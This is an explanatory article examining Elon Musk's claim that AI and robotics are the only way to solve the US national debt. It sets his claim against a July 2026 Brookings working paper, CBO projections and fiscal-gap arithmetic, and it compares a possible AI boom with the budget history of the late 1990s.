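# Can AI solve the US debt? Elon Musk's claim and the Brookings paper that disputes it

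## Debt, deficits and the fiscal gap

The US national debt is the money that the federal government has borrowed and not yet paid back. It stood at more than $39 trillion in mid-2026, and it grows almost every year because the government spends more than it takes in. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, said in 2025 that large-scale artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics are more or less the only thing that will solve the problem, as Pringle reported in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix* (2026). Three economists examined the question in a July 2026 working paper for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that an exceptional rise in productivity from AI could cut the annual deficit by about 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the economy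 produces in a year) by 2036. They also estimate that side effects of AI could cancel more than half of that improvement.

How much Musk and the economists disagree depends on what "the debt" means and what counts as "solving" it. Both terms have several meanings, and people easily confuse them.

### Deficit and debt

The deficit is what the government spends beyond its revenue in one fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The debt is the total it owes from all its past borrowing. If a household that overspends by $5,000 a year cuts that to $1,000, its deficit falls by four fifths, but its debt keeps growing.

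Press coverage of the Brookings paper shows how easily the deficit and the debt are confused. The headline of Pringle's article set the paper's findings against a $40 trillion debt crisis. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, correctly wrote of $2.2 trillion off the deficit, but also described the sum as "wiped clean from America’s bill", which a reader could easily take to mean the debt. Harris and colleagues mean that, in their favourable case, the government's deficit in 2036 is about $2.2 trillion smaller than it otherwise would be. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget forecaster, expects a deficit of $3.1 trillion in that year and a debt to outside lenders of $56 trillion. The $2.2 trillion is about 70 percent of that deficit and about 4 percent of that debt.

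At the end of the decade, the debt would be more than $2.2 trillion below CBO's projection, because deficits would also be smaller in the years before 2036. The debt would still be rising, because a deficit of roughly $0.9 trillion would remain.

The debt is measured in two ways. Gross debt includes money that the Treasury owes to other parts of the government, above all the trust funds behind Social Security, the public pension system. For many years, those funds collected more than they paid out and lent the surplus to the Treasury. Debt held by the public counts only what the government owes to outside lenders, such as pension funds, banks and foreign governments. Fox Business' *US debt set to crush World War II record* reports that CBO projects gross debt of $39.4 trillion and debt held by the public of $32 trillion at the end of fiscal year 2026.

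News reports often use "the national debt" for both gross debt and debt held by the public. Bove wrote that the national debt crossed $39 trillion in May 2026, which is the gross figure. In the same month, Fortune (2026) wrote that the national debt had reached 100 percent of GDP, which is true only of debt held by the public. Gross debt was already at 123 percent of GDP in February, according to the House Budget Committee (2026). Most projections use debt held by the public, because a loan from one government account to another doesn't require borrowing from outside lenders. Most of the argument is about the debt ratio, which is debt held by the public divided by GDP.

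CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published in February, projects that the government will take in $5.60 trillion in fiscal year 2026 and spend $7.45 trillion, leaving a deficit of $1.85 trillion. Interest accounts for $1.04 trillion of the spending. The deficit without interest, called the primary deficit, is $0.81 trillion. It measures how far today's taxes fall short of the cost of today's programmes, whereas the interest bill depends on past borrowing and on interest rates. A government can run a primary surplus and still have a total deficit if its interest bill is larger than the surplus, as happens in the favourable Brookings case.

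### How the debt ratio moves

Economists watch the ratio because a larger economy yields more tax and can carry more debt. Four numbers are enough to work out where it goes from one year to the next:

debt ratio this year = debt ratio last year × (1 + *i*) / (1 + *g*) + *p*

Here *i* is the average interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth rate of nominal GDP (GDP in current dollars, not adjusted for inflation), and *p* is the primary deficit as a share of GDP. Interest increases last year's debt, while GDP growth makes that debt smaller relative to the economy. The government then adds this year's primary deficit.

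CBO's figures for 2026 show the pieces at work. Debt at the end of fiscal year 2025 was 99.4 percent of GDP. Interest of $1.04 trillion on a debt of about $30.2 trillion is an average rate of about 3.4 percent, nominal GDP grows by about 5.1 percent, and the primary deficit is 2.6 percent of GDP. That gives

99.4 × 1.034 / 1.051 + 2.6 ≈ 100.4 percent.

CBO's own projection is 100.6 percent. The difference comes from about $70 billion of borrowing that federal accounting excludes from the deficit, such as money raised to make loans.

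In 2026, growth alone would have lowered the debt-to-GDP ratio by nearly 5 points. Interest added a little over 3 points and the primary deficit added 2.6, so the ratio ended the year slightly higher than it began. The government can run a modest primary deficit without raising the ratio as long as the growth rate exceeds the interest rate. The largest primary deficit that would not have raised the ratio that year was about 1.5 percent of GDP, and the actual deficit was larger.

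This room disappears in the projections. In *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, Auerbach and Gale (2026) calculate from CBO's data that the average interest rate on the debt will exceed nominal growth from 2031, as the Treasury replaces old debt with new debt at higher rates. By 2036 the interest rate is about 4.0 percent and growth about 3.8 percent, so growth no longer fully offsets interest and the whole primary deficit adds to the debt-to-GDP ratio. The gap then widens, and the ratio would rise slowly even if Congress balanced the primary budget.

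The growth rate *g* includes inflation. In January, CBO (2026) forecast nominal growth of 4.8 percent for calendar year 2026 and real growth, which excludes inflation, of 2.2 percent. AI would mainly affect real growth, but faster growth also tends to raise interest rates (*i*) and changes the primary deficit (*p*) through both taxes and spending. Estimating AI's effect on the debt therefore requires estimating all three effects, and much of the disagreement among economists is about *i* and *p*.

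### The baseline

Claims that AI would cut the deficit are usually measured against CBO's baseline, which projects the budget on the assumption that current tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. The figures below for 2026 and 2036 come from CBO's February outlook, and those for 2056 come from CBO's long-term projections as Auerbach and Gale tabulate them. Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation, which is one reason the later ones look so large.

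| Fiscal year | 2026 | 2036 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | $1.9 trillion (5.8% of GDP) | $3.1 trillion (6.7%) | $8.7 trillion (9.1%) |
| Primary deficit | $0.8 trillion (2.6%) | $1.0 trillion (2.1%) | $2.1 trillion (2.2%) |
| Net interest | $1.0 trillion (3.3%) | $2.1 trillion (4.6%) | $6.6 trillion (6.9%) |
| Debt held by the public | $32 trillion (101%) | $56 trillion (120%) | $168 trillion (175%) |

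The previous record for the debt ratio was 106 percent, in 1946. If any row in the table is surprising, I think it is the primary deficit.

The primary deficit, which excludes interest payments, barely changes over thirty years. Nearly all of the growth in the total deficit is interest on earlier borrowing. Once the interest rate on the debt exceeds the economy's growth rate, borrowing to pay that interest makes the debt grow faster than the economy.

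The baseline probably understates future debt. CBO has to assume that temporary tax cuts expire on schedule, although Congress usually extends them. Auerbach and Gale assume that the tax cuts continue and public services hold steady, and their debt ratio reaches 211 percent in 2056. CBO also finished its figures before February 20, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. Auerbach and Gale estimate that losing half of the expected tariff revenue would raise the ratio by 5.9 percentage points in 2036 and 16 points in 2056. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, projects a ratio of 251 percent in 2056, according to the American Action Forum. AI may therefore have to offset more debt than the baseline shows.

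### The AI growth that CBO already counts

CBO's projections already include some effect from AI, which is easiest to state in terms of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more equipment or when a firm gets more out of the workers and equipment it has. Total factor productivity (TFP) isolates the second source by measuring output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a warehouse buys more forklifts, each worker moves more boxes and labour productivity rises, but TFP may not. Software that plans better routes for the same staff and forklifts raises both.

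CBO adds 0.1 percentage point a year to its projection of TFP growth over the coming decade because of AI, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The addition applies to nonfarm businesses, about three quarters of the economy, and CBO has published no figure for later years. The yearly additions accumulate, and Fortune (2026) reported from CBO's outlook that AI makes the economy 1 percent larger by 2036 than it would be otherwise. CBO still expects real growth of only about 1.8 percent a year for most of the decade, partly because the labour force is growing so slowly. The Trump administration expects 3.0 percent, according to the think tank AEI.

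Auerbach and Gale cite a CBO rule of thumb that if productivity growth were 0.1 point a year lower for ten years, the debt ratio would end up about 2.5 points higher. By that rule, the AI gains already in the baseline lower the debt by two or three points of GDP by the mid-2030s, compared with a projected rise of about 20 points. Estimates that start from this baseline, such as those of Dynan and colleagues, measure what AI might add beyond it.

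### What would count as solving the debt

The most modest goal is to stop the debt-to-GDP ratio from rising. The U.S. Treasury's *An Unsustainable Fiscal Path* defines a sustainable policy as one under which the ratio is stable or falling over the long term. The government can meet this goal while running a deficit. CBO projects debt of about 118 percent of GDP at the start of 2036 and GDP growth of 3.8 percent that year. Under those conditions, a deficit of about 4.3 percent of GDP would keep the ratio steady, but CBO projects a deficit of 6.7 percent.

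A more ambitious goal is to lower the ratio of debt to GDP, to leave room for borrowing in the next war or recession. Auerbach and Gale note that the US ratio fell rapidly after past wars because the government ran primary surpluses while interest rates stayed low. The ratio can fall even while the debt grows, provided that GDP grows faster.

To pay off the debt, the government would have to turn its $1.9 trillion deficit into a surplus and keep running one. With a surplus of $1 trillion a year, clearing $32 trillion would take 32 years. Neither the Treasury nor Auerbach and Gale set full repayment as a target.

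Whether AI solves the debt can depend on the goal. In the favourable Brookings case, the deficit is about 2 percent of GDP, which is low enough for the ratio of debt to GDP to fall. That could count as a solution if the goal is to control the ratio, but not if the goal is to eliminate the debt, which would still grow by hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The fiscal gap is the lasting cut in non-interest spending or increase in taxes, as a constant share of GDP, that would bring the debt-to-GDP ratio to a chosen level by a chosen year. Auerbach and Gale estimate that holding the ratio at 99 percent in 2056 would require spending cuts or tax increases of 2.33 percent of GDP every year from 2027. In today's economy, that is about $707 billion a year, equal to 27 percent of income tax revenue or a fifth of all spending other than Social Security, Medicare (public health insurance, mainly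 for older people) and interest.

A change of 2.33 percent of GDP is enough, even though the deficit is heading for 9.1 percent, because it reduces both the primary deficit and the interest bill. Primary deficits in the baseline average about 2 percent of GDP, so a change of this size closes them and leaves a small surplus. The government also borrows less along the way, which reduces its interest bill. At the same interest rate, interest in 2056 would be about 3.9 percent of GDP on a debt of 99 percent of GDP, instead of 6.9 percent on a debt of 175 percent. A deficit of nearly 4 percent of GDP would remain.

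The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If Congress waited until 2032, the gap would be 2.82 percent. If it also extended the temporary tax cuts and maintained services, the gap would be 4.14 percent. With a looser target of 150 percent of GDP and a start in 2027, the gap would be only 0.77 percent. The Treasury, which uses a 75-year horizon instead of a 30-year one, estimates the gap at 4.7 percent, or 6.9 percent if reform begins only in 2046.

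The Brookings figure of about 5 percent of GDP is not directly comparable to the fiscal gap of 2.33 percent, so it does not show that AI would close the gap twice over. The fiscal gap is a change in the primary deficit that starts in 2027 and continues every year. The Brookings figure is the fall in the total deficit, including interest, in 2036 alone, after a decade of unusually fast growth. Auerbach and Gale also hold the economy's performance fixed, so a boom on that scale would change the size of the gap.

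## What Musk claims

Musk has said at least five times since November 2025 that AI and robots are the only way out of the national debt. His wording and the reasons he gives vary.

### Five statements in a year

Musk made the first claim on *People by WTF*, a podcast by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, in an episode that The Singju Post dates to November 30, 2025. He called AI and robotics at very large scale "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis", according to Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*. He said that if machines greatly raise the output of goods and services, output will grow faster than the money supply, probably causing deflation, a general fall in prices. Musk guessed that output growth would overtake money growth "in three years or less", or by late 2028. After that, perhaps, "interest rates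 go to zero" and the debt becomes "a smaller problem than it is". Fortune pointed out that deflation would also increase the real burden of existing debt.

By early January 2026, Musk had forecast double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was "possible within ~5 years," according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank (FAI, 2026). An economy doubles in a little over seven years at 10 percent annual growth, in one year at 100 percent, and in almost forty years at the rate of about 1.8 percent that CBO expects.

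Musk spent part of 2025 running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. On February 5, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he had bothered with cuts if the economy was about to grow that fast. Musk said that waste and fraud were bad in themselves, and that he had hoped to "slow down the bankruptcy of the United States" until AI and robots could help solve the debt. He then corrected himself, saying they were "the only thing that could solve the national debt". Without them, he said, the US was "1000% going to go bankrupt".

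In October, Musk repeated the claim to the biographer Walter Isaacson on the first episode of Isaacson's podcast, *The Builders*. "We're not gonna solve it by trying to save our way there," he said (Stan, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*). By then he was presenting DOGE as proof that the government could not fix its deficit from the inside.

Musk made two more statements about the debt in December. At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, he told shareholders that superintelligent software combined with robotics was probably the only way out of the debt, according to the Russian news site Life.ru in *Искусственный интеллект против триллионов долга* (2026). In an interview three days later, he said that only "superintelligence robots" could save the country from bankruptcy, as Welch (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent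 'Total Societal Collapse'*. This time he added a reason unrelated to politics. Because of benefits for older people, he said, "you would go bankrupt even if you eliminated all waste and fraud" (Previty, 2026, *Elon Musk Claims 'Superintelligence Robots' Could Save U.S. From 'Total Societal Collapse'*).

Musk has a commercial interest in AI and robots. He expects Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, to eventually bring in perhaps 80 percent of the company's revenue, according to *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SpaceX also has an AI division.

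### The argument in premises

Musk has never set the argument out formally. Pieced together from the interviews, it needs five premises:

1. The debt is heading for a crisis.
2. Politicians will not cut spending or raise taxes enough to prevent it.
3. AI and robots will multiply the economy's output.
4. Output on that scale will make the debt bearable.
5. The machines will arrive before the crisis does.

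The prediction of a crisis is the least controversial of these claims, at least in a milder form. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, warned in January 2026 that "some form of crisis is almost inevitable" unless policy changes, Fortune reported. "Bankrupt" is a stronger word, and outright default is unlikely because the US borrows in its own currency and the Federal Reserve can buy Treasury bonds. Musk half concedes this when he complains that the federal government "just prints more money". A crisis would more plausibly take the form of high inflation or a jump in interest rates.

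Musk's favourite statistic, that interest now costs more than the military, is roughly right for 2026 but not very informative. Raising annual defence spending to $1.5 trillion, as President Trump wants to do, would reverse the comparison and make the debt worse.

Almost no one else shares Musk's forecast that output will multiply. He expects double-digit growth by around the middle of 2027, while CBO forecast 2.2 percent for 2026. FAI fitted a standard textbook model to quarterly growth since late 2020. Even one quarter of growth at a 10 percent annual rate would fall well outside the range in which the model places 99 percent of outcomes, so such a quarter would be good evidence that Musk was right. Quartz compared Musk's remarks with a September 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will add at most 0.2 percentage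 points to annual productivity growth, with the peak in 2032. That estimate covers generative AI but not robots, so it doesn't directly test Musk's prediction.

A larger economy would normally make the debt easier to bear because it yields more tax. But FAI points out that if AI mostly makes things cheap or free, people could become much better off while the Treasury collects little more than before. A smartphone does things that no amount of money could buy in 1965, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, because that is what people pay for it. Musk gives different reasons why the debt would become bearable. He suggested to Kamath that interest rates would be zero, and he told The Economist that "Money won't matter in 2036", the last year of the Brookings projections. If he is right, a debt owed in money wouldn't matter either, but no budget model can represent that future.

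Musk expects Tesla to make a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) also notes that nearly everything he announced that day was a target. In the December 6 interview, he predicted billions of robots within 10 to 15 years. He told Patel that he sets deadlines he has about a 50 percent chance of meeting, so "it'll be late half the time". It is impossible to say how long a delay would be too long, because nobody knows when the crisis would come.

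### Necessary or enough

"AI is the only thing that can solve the debt" means that the debt can't be solved without AI, and strongly suggests that AI will be enough to solve it. Musk moves between these two claims. "The only thing that could solve" the debt means that AI is necessary, while "the only thing that's going to solve" it also means that AI will succeed. He promises less when he says that the debt becomes "a smaller problem."

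Musk claims both that AI would be enough to solve the debt and that nothing else could, and one claim could be false even if the other is true. If AI doubled growth and Congress spent the proceeds, AI would not have been enough, but it might still have been necessary. If Congress closed the fiscal gap next year with a tax rise, AI would not have been necessary, however much it might have helped. Harris and colleagues' estimates almost entirely concern whether AI would be enough, and they leave open whether anything else could solve the debt.

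### Testing "only"

The "only" in Musk's claim is arithmetically false, because any mix of tax rises and cuts worth about $707 billion a year would close Auerbach and Gale's fiscal gap. Natasha Sarin, a law professor who co-founded the Yale Budget Lab, a nonpartisan research centre, discussed some of the options in *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. In a paper, she and Kimberly Clausing propose raising about $15 trillion from ordinary taxes. They would raise the rate on capital gains, end the rule that lets heirs escape tax on gains made during the owner's lifetime, and charge the largest companies up to 28 percent on their profits instead of 21. If the $15 trillion is a ten-year total, as is usual in budget estimates, it comes to $1.5 trillion a year, well above the gap. Sarin also says the government fails to collect about $700 billion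 a year in taxes that people already owe. That is about the size of the gap, though no tax authority collects everything it is owed.

Musk's numbers don't add up, even allowing for his point about older people. In the December 6 interview he put waste and fraud at around $2 trillion a year, which is more than the whole deficit for 2026 and nearly three times Auerbach and Gale's figure. Their projections already include the rising cost of Social Security and Medicare. If there really were $2 trillion of waste a year, removing it would keep the debt under control for decades, even as the population ages.

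There probably isn't enough government waste for cutting it to solve the debt. In February Musk had put the waste at at least $750 billion, arguing that nobody could believe the government was more than 90 percent efficient. Patel called this a strange way to estimate fraud and cited an inspector general's finding of roughly $10 billion a year in Social Security. If waste is closer to the lower figure, Musk is right that removing it would fall well short of what is needed. Congress could still raise taxes or change benefits.

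Musk's remaining claim is a political judgment that the remedies exist but Washington won't use them. His evidence is DOGE. He told Patel that cutting even obvious fraud was extremely difficult because the government "has to operate on who's complaining", and people who lose a payment always have a sympathetic story. He singled out one success, a rule requiring each Treasury payment to carry a code showing which appropriation it came from. He thinks it will probably save $100 billion to $200 billion a year. Even the top of that range is less than a third of $707 billion. He told Isaacson that almost nobody in the White House, Congress or the courts truly wants to cut spending, with a few exceptions such as Senator Rand Paul.

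This is real evidence, and people who disagree with Musk about AI share some of his pessimism. Sarin told Patterson that there are ideas for fixing the budget but that the will to use them has been missing in recent history. Musk could also point to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, which he said undermined DOGE's work.

But DOGE was a narrow test. Musk formally spent four months in the White House, looking for waste from inside the executive branch. Congress controls taxes and benefit formulas, where most of the money is. DOGE never proposed a tax rise, so its failure doesn't show that tax rises are impossible. Some of that failure was also its own doing. Agencies had to rehire critical staff it had cut, according to Fortune.

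Stan reports that Musk has said cuts could happen if Trump made them his main goal. That is a large concession, because a president's priorities can change at the next election. Sarin points to the budget surpluses of the Clinton years. The Social Security trust fund will also run out during the next president's time in office, and she hopes this will force a decision, though she acknowledges that Congress might borrow more instead. A defensible version of Musk's claim would be that AI is the only remedy that doesn't require politicians to impose losses on voters. His four months at DOGE are not enough to predict whether politicians will ever do that.

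### Growing out of it at 3 percent

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a more modest claim. According to *马斯克：美债问题只能靠AI和机器人解决* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, he has said that the country can hope to grow its way out of its debt if growth reaches 3 percent. At a Group of 20 meeting in North Carolina, he too used the word "only", saying that growth was the only way out for a world awash in debt. But his claim doesn't require triple-digit growth or the end of money. He presumably has the debt ratio in mind, as Patterson assumes.

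Even so, 3 percent looks too low on its own. Patterson's figures make the sum easy to follow. The real interest rate on the debt (the rate after inflation) is about 1.4 percent. With debt at about 100 percent of GDP, growth has to exceed that rate by the size of the primary deficit, 2.6 points, to keep the ratio flat:

1.4 + 2.6 = 4.0 percent a year.

The economy is growing at about 2 percent a year, so growth would have to double to about 4 percent and stay at that rate for a decade. At 3 percent growth, the government could run a primary deficit of only about 1.6 percent of GDP without raising the debt-to-GDP ratio. Bessent's figure would be enough if the primary deficit also shrank by one percent of GDP. Higher tax revenue from faster growth might provide part of that reduction.

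Sarin replies to Bessent that growth would need to be "in the fours", which is what very optimistic technologists predict. In the moderate case her Budget Lab colleagues studied, AI raises productivity growth from about 1.8 percent to about 2.5 percent a year over the next decade. The US managed something similar in the decade after the internet arrived. But GDP growth is roughly productivity growth plus workforce growth, and Sarin expects the workforce to shrink. The moderate case would then leave GDP growth below even Bessent's 3 percent.

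Between 2002 and 2024, according to FAI, annual growth passed 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing bubble, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Sarin doesn't rule out a boom on the scale that Bessent or Musk hopes for, but she objects to treating it as the base case when planning a budget.

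## The Brookings model and its favourable case

Ben Harris, William Overcash and Neil Mehrotra suppose that a boom happens and ask what it would do to the federal budget. Harris directs economic studies at Brookings, where Overcash also works. Mehrotra is a policy advisor at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, though he doesn't speak for the Fed here. They released the study on July 1, 2026 as a working paper, which economists use to circulate results for comment before final publication.

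The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns against rising federal debt, helped pay for the paper. The conclusion that AI won't fix the budget on its own suits the foundation, and Musk's claim suits a company that plans to sell robots. But the paper's favourable case includes larger savings than some sceptics would have conceded. Two weeks before the paper appeared, Riedl (2026) had argued in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget* that AI was unlikely to save the trillions of dollars a year that would spare Congress hard decisions. AI saves about that much in 2036 in Harris and colleagues' favourable case.

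The economists' summary doesn't mention Musk. Pringle set Musk's claim beside their results in Fortune the day after publication. The economists are responding to a broader group they call "techno-optimists". They find it understandable that people see AI as a silver bullet, given how much companies are investing in it and how much it might still raise productivity.

*The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, February 2025) estimated how AI would change spending on old-age programmes through death rates, the price of health care and the demand for it. Depending on the kind of AI shock, the paper projected an annual deficit in 2044 anywhere from 1.63 percent of GDP higher to 0.82 percent lower. The 2026 paper adds the rest of the budget, including the tax revenue that a larger economy would bring in.

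### Four scenarios

The new model has a macroeconomic side, which covers growth and interest rates, and a budget side, which turns them into revenue, spending and deficits over ten years. Some of its channels would operate in any productivity boom: GDP rises, and interest rates tend to rise with it. Others are specific to AI, such as a fall in death rates or a military race between countries. Harris and colleagues run four scenarios:

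- a traditional shock, in which productivity rises across the whole economy, as it might with any widely useful technology
- a labour-market shock, in which AI also drives people out of work
- a health shock, in which AI's main effects are on medicine and how long people live
- a composite of the other three.

Harris and colleagues use the traditional shock as their benchmark and write that AI's side effects could offset more than half of the gain in that scenario. Pringle puts the loss at half in the best case and two thirds in the worst.

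The model covers ten years, the usual window for federal budget estimates, which is short for this question. CBO expects the debt ratio to rise by about 20 percentage points by 2036 and by another 55 in the two decades after that, so most of the increase comes after the model ends. A larger economy would continue to produce more tax revenue after 2036, and people who live longer would continue to draw pensions. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger over thirty years.

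### From higher output to a smaller deficit

In the traditional scenario, workers and machines produce more, and incomes rise with output. The government taxes those incomes, so it collects more without raising tax rates. Harris and colleagues conclude from past experience that, in the long run, revenue grows roughly in proportion to GDP, so if the economy is 10 percent larger, the Treasury collects about 10 percent more.

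CBO's figures show what this is worth. They imply a GDP of about $46.5 trillion in 2036. Federal revenue is about 17.5 percent of GDP in 2026, and if that share holds, every extra trillion dollars of output brings in about $175 billion. CBO expects a primary deficit of about $1.0 trillion in 2036. To close it with revenue alone, GDP would have to be about 12 percent above the projection:

$1.0 trillion / 0.175 ≈ $5.7 trillion, or 12 percent of $46.5 trillion.

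This assumes that spending stays at the dollar amounts in CBO's baseline. If Congress spent the extra revenue, or if benefits grew along with wages, the economy would have to be even larger.

In the traditional scenario, the government gets past this point, and primary deficits "turn negative", in the wording Pringle quotes. The government then borrows less each year, so it owes less interest. At the average interest rate of 4.0 percent that Auerbach and Gale expect for 2036, each trillion dollars not borrowed saves $40 billion a year.

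The total deficit in 2036 falls from $3.1 trillion to roughly $0.9 trillion. If interest costs were still the $2.1 trillion that CBO projects, a deficit of that size would require a primary surplus of $1.2 trillion. Interest costs would probably be lower after a decade of reduced borrowing, unless interest rates rose substantially, so a smaller surplus would be enough.

Higher productivity could also reduce spending directly. Harris and colleagues argue that health care has "substantial misallocation and inefficiency", and the government is one of its largest customers through Medicare and Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. Better administration could lower the cost of both without cutting anyone's benefits. In this scenario, the economists agree with the people they are answering, writing that "the techno-optimists are validated."

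### Four points or five

Harris and colleagues give two figures for their main result that don't seem to match. In their summary, annual deficits fall from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, a drop of 4 points, but the summary also gives the cut as about 5 points by 2036.

The two figures probably differ because they have different starting points. The deficit is 5.8 percent of GDP in 2026, and CBO expects it to reach 6.7 percent in 2036. A deficit of about 2 percent in 2036 would be about 4 points below today's and nearly 5 points below CBO's projection for that year.

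The dollar amount fits this reading. A saving of $2.2 trillion is 4.7 percent of the GDP that CBO projects for 2036, whereas 4 percent would be about $1.9 trillion. Bove treats the fall from 6 to 2 percent as equivalent to $2.2 trillion, which mixes the two comparisons.

The press was harsher on AI than the paper is. Bove's headline called the saving "already half fake", as if the side effects were certain, while Harris and colleagues write that they "could" or "might" occur. This caveat is in the first bullet point of their summary, though Bove says they bury it in their conclusion. Pringle's headline says that even the most optimistic scenario "won't fill the hole". That is correct only if filling the hole means balancing the budget, since the debt ratio would fall in the traditional scenario.

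### How large a boom this takes

Harris and colleagues describe the shock as "once-in-a-generation". CBO's figures allow a rough estimate of how much growth would produce their result. Suppose that faster growth only raises revenue, by 17.5 cents per dollar of extra GDP, and saves interest, at about 4 percent, on whatever the government no longer has to borrow. A deficit $2.2 trillion smaller in 2036 would then require an economy about 23 percent larger than CBO projects. To get there, real growth would have to be a little over 2 percentage points higher every year for ten years, at about 4 percent a year instead of about 1.8 percent.

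The estimate leaves out several effects that could change it. The extra growth needed would be smaller if AI also made health care cheaper or if revenue rose faster than GDP, and larger if interest rates or benefit payments rose with the economy. An article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, summarising research from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a change of 0.1 point in annual productivity growth moves the deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. The simple method above gives about $450 billion. Using the lower CSIS figure, it would take roughly 3 points of extra growth a year to save $2.2 trillion in 2036.

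The favourable case requires far more growth from AI than the 0.1 percentage point a year that CBO has added for it. The US economy last sustained growth above 4 percent from 1997 to 2000, around when the government last ran surpluses.

### The precedent of the 1990s

Bove cites earlier Brookings research for the claim that the internet boom raised annual tax revenue by 2.2 percent of GDP. The source is apparently an article Riedl published with Brookings in May 2026. Another version of it, the Tax Policy Center's *How Did The Budget Get Balanced In The Late 1990s?*, traces the boom to corporate restructuring and heavy investment in the early internet, which lifted business activity and share prices. Much of the extra revenue came from taxes on capital gains, the profits from selling shares or other assets. Unemployment also fell, so the government spent less on benefits.

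Tax rises and defence cuts helped the 1990s boom turn the deficit into a surplus. According to Fortune (2023), the deficit was just under 5 percent of GDP in 1992. In his first year in office, President Clinton raised income taxes on high earners, corporate taxes, taxes on Social Security benefits and the petrol tax. After the Soviet Union collapsed, defence spending fell from 4.3 percent of GDP in 1993 to 2.9 percent in 2000. By then the government had a surplus of more than 2 percent of GDP, an improvement of about 7 points in eight years. The 2.2 points of boom revenue account for just under a third of that improvement, and the defence cuts for about a fifth.

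Demographics also helped. Social Security spending fell from 4.6 percent of GDP in 1993 to 4.2 percent by the end of the decade because the baby boomers had not yet begun to retire, as the Mercatus Center's *US Federal Budget Restraint in the 1990s* explains. Medicare spending also fell as a share of GDP in the later years, partly because of reforms in 1997. An AI boom in the 2030s would have to offset the costs of an older population, without the savings that followed the end of the Cold War.

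Economists disagree about how much credit the politicians deserve. Riedl calls the end of the deficit "largely a temporary historical accident", in a passage that TaxProf Blog (2026) reproduces. An older Brookings article gives more weight to policy. It compares the 1990s with the expansion of the 1980s, when the economy grew faster but the government never reached a surplus, and argues that the surplus would not have appeared if Congress and the president had repeated the budget mistakes of the 1980s. I find that comparison persuasive up to a point. Luck may explain why balancing the budget was so easy in the 1990s, but the 1980s show that a government can run large deficits even when growth is strong.

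The surplus disappeared in fiscal year 2002. Share prices had crashed, reducing capital gains revenue, and there had been a recession. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and again in 2003, and the government was soon paying for wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Federal revenue fell from about 20 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 16 percent in 2004, more than reversing the gain from the boom. Bove's statement that the deficit shrank by roughly 60 percent between 1992 and 2002 leaves out the budget's move into surplus and back into deficit between those years.

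Productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004, even after the surplus collapsed. The Treasury had come to depend on share prices, which can fall even while a technology keeps making workers more productive. The same could happen with AI, since investors have already bid up the shares of AI companies in expectation of future profits.

The internet boom is therefore a weaker precedent for the favourable case than it first appears. It brought in revenue worth 2.2 percent of GDP, much of it temporary, while in the traditional scenario AI cuts the deficit by nearly 5 percent of GDP. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the deficit figure also includes interest saved over a decade. Revenue also grew faster than the economy in the 1990s, whereas Harris and colleagues expect it to grow at about the same pace as the economy. That growth would be less dramatic, but it should also be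 less fragile.

### Why the growth rate matters most

GDP growth has "by far the largest effect" on the deficit of any variable in the model because it changes nearly the whole tax base and compounds. An extra 0.1 point of growth a year makes the economy about 1 percent larger after ten years, which at CBO's projected GDP would add about $80 billion in revenue in 2036. Bove reports that Harris and colleagues expect AI to add around $60 billion to interest costs that year. An error of 0.1 point in the growth forecast would therefore matter more than the entire increase in interest costs.

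Much of the disagreement with Musk is about the growth rate. He expects growth several times faster than anything in the 1990s. Growth outweighs every other factor in the model, so it would project a much better budget if he were right. The paper can't show that he is wrong about growth, because growth is an input to its model.

Economic evidence so far doesn't settle whether AI will bring a productivity boom. Labour productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. If AI caused the increase, a boom may already have begun, but CSIS thinks the pattern across industries suggests another cause. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the research, firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later let them go, which raised output per worker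 without new technology. Industries that had hoarded labour saw larger gains, while six measures of AI use did not predict which industries improved.

Total factor productivity gives a similar picture. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure, which corrects for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by 2.5 percent. If the recent productivity gains are a one-off adjustment and fade, the government could have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more over the next decade. The Brookings saving happens to be the same amount, but it is for 2036 alone.

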